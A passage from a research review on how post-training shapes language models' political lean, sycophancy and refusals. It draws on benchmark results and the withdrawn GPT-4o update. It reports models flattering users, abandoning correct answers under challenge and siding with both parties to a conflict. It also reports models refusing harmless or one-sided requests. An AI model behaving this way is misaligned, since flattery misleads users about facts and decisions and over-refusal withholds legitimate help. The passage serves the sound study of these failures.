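where *h* is the list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text at the 18th of the model's 32 layers. Positive scores lie on the Republican side. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 with a standard deviation of 0.235. The instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the spread fell more than threefold.

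The probe was trained on the instruct model, and the same direction may mean something else in the base model. For this reason, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Some of their wider spread could come from differences unrelated to party. Even the instruct model's scores are a poor guide to its text. Nearly all of them were on the Republican side although the answers were balanced, which Tam attributes mostly to the average of the tweets used in the analysis and to the model's formal style.

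The last part of the study used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. Tam steered the base and instruct models along directions associated with specific content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. The base model called diversity programmes "a joke" or "a moral imperative", depending on the direction, while the instruct model's text stayed balanced. In the earlier study, however, steering the instruct model along the whole partisan direction brought back partisan text, though it sometimes favoured the opposite side from the one intended.

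Tam concludes that training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its output without removing it. This is plausible, but the instruct model may just need stronger steering. At the same setting, steering along the whole direction moves the score about eight times as far as steering along the strongest of the narrower directions. The model also has to keep some partisan knowledge, because it could not summarise each side's arguments fairly without representing them.

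The same model did less well on a multiple-choice test. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models for their stance on the position in each post. Each model answered five differently worded questions by choosing "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

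| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across wordings | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Gemma seems much less consistent after tuning, but its agreement score barely changes when neutral and unsure answers are excluded. Most of the new inconsistency comes from answering "neutral" to one wording and taking a side on another, not from switching sides between wordings.

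All three models became more neutral, but they still chose an option other than "neutral" between 78% and 89% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote neutral text on all of Tam's prompts, answered "neutral" only 11.4% of the time here. Training had taught it to write in a balanced way, but this mostly did not carry over to picking answers from a list.

### Which stage changes a model's politics

Some political differences arise in pretraining and barely change afterwards. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict texts from different parties. Their main measure was perplexity, which for a text *t* of *L* tokens is

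PPL(*t*) = 2^( −(1/*L*) · log₂ *P*(*t*) )

where *P*(*t*) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Lower values mean better prediction. They also ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, using a related measure based on characters, with 4 points for the best-predicted family and 0 for the worst. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democratic parties averaged 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalist parties 0.4 to 0.8.

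Base models and their instruction-tuned versions had difficulty predicting European Parliament speeches from the same parties, with a correlation of 0.99. Unusual vocabulary or style can also make a text hard to predict, so this doesn't mean that the models share the views of social democrats. But poorly predicted parties also tended to get worse translations, so the difference can affect users even if every answer is neutral in tone.

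The stances a model expresses are easier to change, and SFT seems to cause most of the change. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that SFT brings a model's stances into line with its training examples, and that preference training on widely used datasets then changes them very little. Preference training did shift them when the researchers used artificial comparisons in which the chosen and rejected answers expressed clearly different values. The odds rule for RLHF predicts this pattern, because a trait becomes more common only if it is associated with higher reward.

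Liu and colleagues trained models on survey questions that most Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another, varying the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100%. On reworded versions of those questions, the models' answers were more lopsided than the training data. This happened both with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

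The researchers started with a model that leaned strongly to one party. A second round of SFT on balanced data brought it back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, while DPO on the same data left it close to where it had started. A developer who uses balanced comparisons can therefore still end up with a slanted model if the SFT data was slanted.

### The dispute over left-leaning answers

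The view that RLHF makes models lean left rests largely on questionnaires. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. It confirmed earlier reports that some models trained on human feedback lean left. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that RLHF made models express stronger, less neutral views on gun rights and immigration.

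Reward models are one possible cause. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that openly available reward models scored left-wing statements higher on average than matched right-wing ones. The gap was wider in the larger reward models, though these also differed in training data and method. By the odds rule, such a gap would push a language model to the left if its answers contained bare political statements. However, a real assistant can also write a balanced answer, which might score higher than either statement.

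Tam argues that much of the apparent conflict between questionnaire studies and studies that find balanced text comes from the questionnaires themselves. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Forced choice can also exaggerate a tiny preference. A researcher who records only the more likely answer gets the same result from a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% as from one that gives it 100%.

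Questionnaire results are also unstable. Lerner and Yvon cite three studies in which the wording of a prompt changed the answers, and note that even swapping "agree or disagree" for "disagree or agree" may do so. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, sampled 300 ways of giving the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, to eight open models. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected their scores. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models may also be adapting to the presumed politics of whoever is asking.

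*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) replies that so many studies have found a left-wing bias that it must exist. Numbers alone are not convincing here, because studies that share a method can share its errors. Results from tests without a forced choice carry more weight:

- In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The exception, Grok, averaged −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero.
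- Osman and colleagues allowed neutral answers and also had models write replies to the posts. Most models still favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans, though the tone of the posts may have played a part, since the models often objected to partisan attacks.
- A 2025 study by Röttger and colleagues, which Lerner and Yvon summarise, had models write freely about debated issues and found their texts much closer to the positions of Democrats than of Republicans.

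These results suggest that the lean is not just a product of the forced-choice format, though Tam is right that a forced choice can't show whether a model writes balanced text. Most of the results describe finished models, so they don't establish that RLHF caused the lean. One exception is a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF.

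Neutrality is also not always the right goal. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 24 questions directly to nine models, which almost always took a side. All nine answered yes when asked whether women should have the same rights as men, and few people would prefer a neutral answer to that. Other questions asked which of two countries was justified in a dispute, wording that encouraged the model to choose one.

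### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automatic test that compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as an essay, a funny story or an assessment of the evidence, but from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers separately on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals.

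| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but scored 28 points lower on even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, although it acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama 4. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want rebuttals in it, so more caveats are not necessarily better.

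Claude's published scores combine the effects of its training and its system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In training, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for traits such as discussing politics without revealing a liberal or conservative identity. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which included instructions to give balanced information and avoid loaded terms. Grok 4 and Llama 4 also had their own system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

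Instructing a model to be balanced can make it less helpful. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. The models' rhetoric became more consistent across political subjects, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But graders that pass most pairs will often agree by chance, so the 92% is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems.

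Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4, as Anthropic explains in an appendix. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which one side received clearly better arguments. Claude graded these pairs as failures. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a neutral non-answer counts as equal treatment.

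A model can write neutral text and still help political sides unequally. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam had found neutral on every prompt. Even when instructed to be unbiased, it treated only 82% of pairs even-handedly. After SFT on articles with a progressive or conservative slant, the figure fell to 49.8%, so imitation alone can remove much of a model's even-handedness.

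### OpenAI's test and what people perceive

OpenAI scores each answer separately. Its test, described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults:

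- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote did not score zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions caused more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

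The two companies' tests can give different results for the same model. An answer can pass all of OpenAI's checks and still be weaker than the answer someone on the other side would have received. Anthropic's test would detect that difference, but a model that amplified every user's political language to the same degree could pass it.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

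Both companies used their own models as graders, which makes outside judgments valuable. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions without knowing which model had written them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived a left-wing slant in nearly every model.

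A perceived slant is not always a bias. If supporters of one party reject a well-established fact, a correct answer will look slanted to them. But rejection of facts can't easily explain why Democrats also saw the models as favouring their own side. Simply instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so at least part of it came from wording that the models could change without more training.

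### Results from 2026

The best models' scores on Anthropic's test had changed little by May 2026. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, ran that test and their own benchmark on several newer models. Their benchmark pairs different subjects that play similar roles in American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the model uses the same rhetoric for both. "Helpfulness consistency" is, despite its name, the average helpfulness of single answers.

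| Model | Anthropic's test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

Grok 4.3's 53% is not directly comparable with the 96% that Grok 4 scored in November 2025. Phan and colleagues used a different grader, and Anthropic had tested Grok 4 with its system prompt.

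Sentiment consistency scores are much lower than those on Anthropic's test, partly because the benchmark is stricter. In one clear case of unequal treatment, a model asked to attack Christianity wrote a long list of harms, but when asked to attack Islam it declined and offered a more limited critique. Other differences are harder to judge. Obama and Reagan, for example, did different things, so fair accounts of them need not have the same tone.

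Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged opposing views in political discussions substantially more often than Opus 4.7, but this does not show whether it helped both sides equally.

Most of these tests are in English and cover American politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by having them write paired responses for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. The study's grader found unequal treatment in 14.5% of pairs, but the total depended heavily on the grader. Three graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of pairs as even-handed, though they agreed more closely on which topics had problems. The models treated only 60% to 75% of pairs evenly on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. When treatment was unequal, it favoured the side supporting the policy or position 11.5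 times as often as the side opposing it.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where each model's supposedly neutral text fell between its own arguments for and against. The prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is a poor guide to a model's position.

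Refusals can make treatment unequal even when the answers are balanced. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two large Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises greatly reduced the two models' bias scores.

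The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve balance comes from an experiment in which Phan and colleagues rewarded it explicitly. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, half of them aimed at balanced wording and half at helpfulness. For the first half, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was

reward = (score for balance) × (score for helpfulness)

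The score for balance was highest midway between the two examples. Because the scores were multiplied, a vague answer scored low even if it was neutral. After training, the model's score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The model that graded these results was different from the one that supplied the rewards.

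This reinforcement learning used an AI judge's feedback and no human ratings, so it was not RLHF in the strict sense. The result shows that such training can make a model more balanced when it is rewarded for balance, but not that training on ordinary human preferences would do the same. The judge's two examples also set the midpoint. If one example were more extreme than the other, or if the evidence clearly favoured one side, training towards the middle would produce an answer that sounded balanced but was not fair or accurate.

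## Agreeing with the user

A model that gives balanced answers to neutral political questions may still agree with anyone who states an opinion. Suppose three people ask about rent control. The first only wants to know whether it works, and the model gives the arguments on both sides. The second is a landlord who thinks it ruins housing, and the third is a tenant who thinks it keeps families in their homes. The model tells both the landlord and the tenant that they are right. It could still pass an even-handedness test, because it supports both sides equally well. To detect the problem, a researcher has to ask the same question several times and change only the opinion the user states.

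*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, because agreeing with a user is often right. Calling a user's weak business plan brilliant would be sycophantic. Gently telling someone their tax calculation is wrong is polite, and helping a user paint a room orange is deferring on a matter of taste.

A model should also change its answer for a good reason, such as a user pointing out a slip in its arithmetic. Even a bare objection is some evidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 90% chance of being right, and users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

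0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

The model should then be less confident, but it should keep its answer.

### Evidence from early assistants

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that began with a biography revealing the user's views on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models chose the user's view more often, and some did so over 90% of the time. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as the others. The study therefore shows that RLHF did not remove sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that RLHF caused it. A base model may choose the user's view because text that opens with a conservative's biography usually continues with conservative opinions.

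In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues mostly used more natural requests to test five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

| Task | What the user said | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on an argument, poem or mathematical solution | That they liked or disliked it, or had or had not written it | Feedback shifted towards the user's opinion |
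| Answer a factual question, then respond to a challenge | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Answer a factual question | That they thought a wrong answer was right, but weren't sure | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most |
| Analyse a famous poem | The wrong poet's name | Assistants often repeated the name, although they could identify the real poet |

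All five had learned from human feedback, so the results can't show what they would have done without it. To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a regression predicted the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

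Some of that preference is legitimate, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model grade how much each answer agreed with the user, in Anthropic's data and two other sets of human comparisons. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

| Claims in the prompt | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
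| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Anthropic's raters mostly rewarded agreement with claims that were valid. Arena's voters favoured agreement even more when users were wrong about morals or relationships. The raters for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred answers that disagreed with the user. These groups did not share a single preference for flattery, but a model trained on many examples of justified agreement might learn the simpler rule that agreement earns a reward.

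Sharma and colleagues also tested how selecting answers or training a model for higher reward scores affects sycophancy. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the answers became less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, repeated mistakes and biased feedback became more common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed.

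In another experiment, the reward model compared persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it. It scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is little evidence of a preference for agreement, because a bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The reward model usually preferred corrections with an explanation, but it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also preferred corrections with an explanation, but less reliably on harder questions. They had no internet access and were not the people who held the misconceptions, so their errors show how persuasive a falsehood can be rather than how much people enjoy agreement.

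### How raters' bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one answer from each group, can make the reward model score one group above the other. The bias is

*B* = average of log( *P* / (1 − *P*) )

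where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, and the average runs over the starting model's answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, *B* is therefore the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. When *B* is positive, light training against the reward makes the model more sycophantic.

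Raters can choose agreement more often than not without causing this. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but the tenth contains a correction so good that they choose agreement only 1% of the time. They prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet

*B* = 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so the average score favours correction. Writing a few excellent corrections can therefore matter more than slightly improving many mediocre ones.

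Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, even when they disagree with the user, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. None of the studies covered here tested this prediction.

The team tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but a model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart.

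Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation of the odds rule, where *W*₁ and *W*₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait, the penalty is

λ = (1/*k*) · log( *W*₁ / *W*₀ )

or zero if *W*₁ is smaller than *W*₀. Subtracting λ from the score multiplies an answer's weight by *W*₀ / *W*₁, which exactly cancels the increase in the odds. If ordinary training would have raised the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 45%, it now stays at 10%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence.

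The correction does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. It also requires a program that can reliably detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not test it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling.

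### Sycophancy without biased raters

Instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring its answers for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and obtained two sets of instructions for each, one prioritising the value and the other its opposite. The request for these instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the ones for supportiveness still rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views.

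After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of instructions and 36.9% with the second. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen those values to produce it, and with randomly chosen values the direction varied. Still, only the instructions differed within each pair, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

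In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) identify a less obvious source of sycophancy, the models that write the answers used in comparisons. They asked OLMo 3 7B, an open model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

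Many of the DPO comparisons paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. OLMo gave in 35% of the time when the researchers trained it only on these pairs, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

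The comparisons showed no obvious preference for agreement. Only 11 contained a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in in any of them. The preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that any push toward agreement came from small contributions across many examples.

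Training OLMo to resemble the larger model may instead have made it more obedient in general, and therefore more sycophantic. Larger models follow instructions better, and several of the challenges were orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately". Under either explanation, DPO could make the model more sycophantic without any human rater preferring sycophantic answers.

### Which stage contributes most

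In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after every stage of training. Their opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues, and a score of 50% means the model agrees and disagrees equally often. Their challenge test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
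| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Challenges | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Challenges | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Challenges | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

If we include a third test, which measured social sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo's score on opinions rose most in the last training stage, which rewarded verifiable answers and used no preferences.

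Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible for sycophancy, because the SFT models' scores were at least 92% of the scores after preference training. But on the opinion test, only the excess over 50% is relevant. For Tülu 3, that excess was 34.8 points after SFT and 42.0 after DPO, so 83% of it was already present after SFT, and DPO added noticeably to it. Much of the SFT data also came from other companies' models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy learned by imitation may have come from that training.

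The two studies found different effects for OLMo 3. DPO raised its rate of giving in by 20 points in one and by about 3 in the other. The studies used different questions and challenges, and in the second, OLMo already gave in 60.5% of the time before DPO, which left less room for an increase. In both studies, Tülu 3's original DPO stage made giving in slightly less common. The effect of preference training on sycophancy evidently depends on the comparisons used, and the evidence does not support calling preference training the main cause of sycophancy in every model.

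### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considered this a safety problem because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

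The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A change in weights alone can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and users' ratings score it 1 above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.35 behind. With 60% of the weight, it ends up 0.10 ahead. (These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI did not publish its own.)

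Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because flattery is likely to raise approval.

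OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change training and system prompts.

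This is the best-known case in which user feedback appears to have made a deployed model more sycophantic. It provides limited evidence about the cause because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish results for a model trained without the new reward.

### Social sycophancy

People who ask for personal advice often state no belief that anyone could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore test whether models protect a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image that people want to have of themselves. They measure four forms of this:

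- Validation means endorsing the user's feelings or point of view.
- Indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing sycophancy means accepting a doubtful premise without questioning it.
- Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of answers on average, compared with 22% of answers written by people. The models were indirect in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people. The gap was similar on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, even though the community had judged these posters to be in the wrong.

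These gaps are an imprecise measure of excess, because commenters on that forum can be blunt and someone in distress may benefit from comfort that a stranger would not offer. The moral test depends less on what counts as normal kindness. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the community had sided with the original poster, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's perspective. On average, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, if the retelling made the second party's behaviour sound better than it was.

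SFT seems to matter more than preference training here too. In the three models that Yang and colleagues studied, average scores on parts of ELEPHANT rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after SFT. Preference training then changed them by at most 4 points.

Social sycophancy was still common in 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models through both the API, which developers use, and the apps that the public uses. The table combines all four forms of social sycophancy.

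| Model | API | App |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek sided with both parties to a conflict 82.3% of the time through the API but 43.0% of the time in its app. The apps may add hidden instructions or other features, though the study could not tell which of them mattered. A rate measured only through the API or only in the app therefore can't be generalized to the model as a whole, and it shouldn't be attributed entirely to training.

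Models differ even more in how often they endorse specific claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The models' rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A model with a low rate on this test might still soften criticism more than it should, because the test does not cover every social form of sycophancy.

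### Training against sycophancy

Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the comparisons reward the right answers. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train three versions of Llama 3 8B, each to reduce one form of sycophancy (validation, indirectness or framing). The preferred answer affirmed the user when people had done so and didn't when they hadn't. The table shows how many percentage points each version was above or below the human rate for the form it was trained to reduce.

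| Form | Advice: before → after | Forum posts: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | +59 → −12 | +58 → −3 |
| Indirectness | +73 → −4 | +75 → +11 |
| Framing | +30 → +32 | +35 → +41 |

Training nearly eliminated the gap between the model and people in validation and indirectness on most of these measures, and on advice it made the model less validating than people. It did not help with framing. Questioning a premise may be harder to learn than dropping a phrase such as "your feelings are valid", because the model has to notice what is wrong with the premise. The version trained against indirectness also sided with both parties more often, in 75% of conflicts instead of 68%.

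Instructing models to be less sycophantic "when it is appropriate" worked poorly. They tended to apply the instruction to nearly every answer or almost none.

Training can also make a model too resistant to correction, and many tests would miss this. Blank and colleagues, for example, challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

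## Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

A test with only harmful requests has a similar flaw, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fu and his co-authors credited RLHF with teaching models to reject "improper questions". Checking that claim requires measuring both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Several kinds of answer are easy to confuse:

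- A refusal declines to do what the user asked.
- An over-refusal declines a request that is harmless.
- Partial help does the safe part of a task and leaves out the rest, such as giving an overview of car theft without instructions for stealing a car.
- Evasion avoids the request without giving a reason, for example with a stock phrase or a change of subject.

Refusing is also different from being safe. A model can misunderstand a harmful request and write something useless, which is harmless but isn't a refusal. It can also apologise and then do harm by giving the instructions anyway. Declining because the model doesn't know the answer needs separate tests.

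### Two error rates

Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and *B* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, call these the correct refusal rate and the over-refusal rate. If *h* is the share of all requests that are harmful, the share of refusals that are mistakes is

(1 − *h*) · *B* / ( *h* · *H* + (1 − *h*) · *B* )

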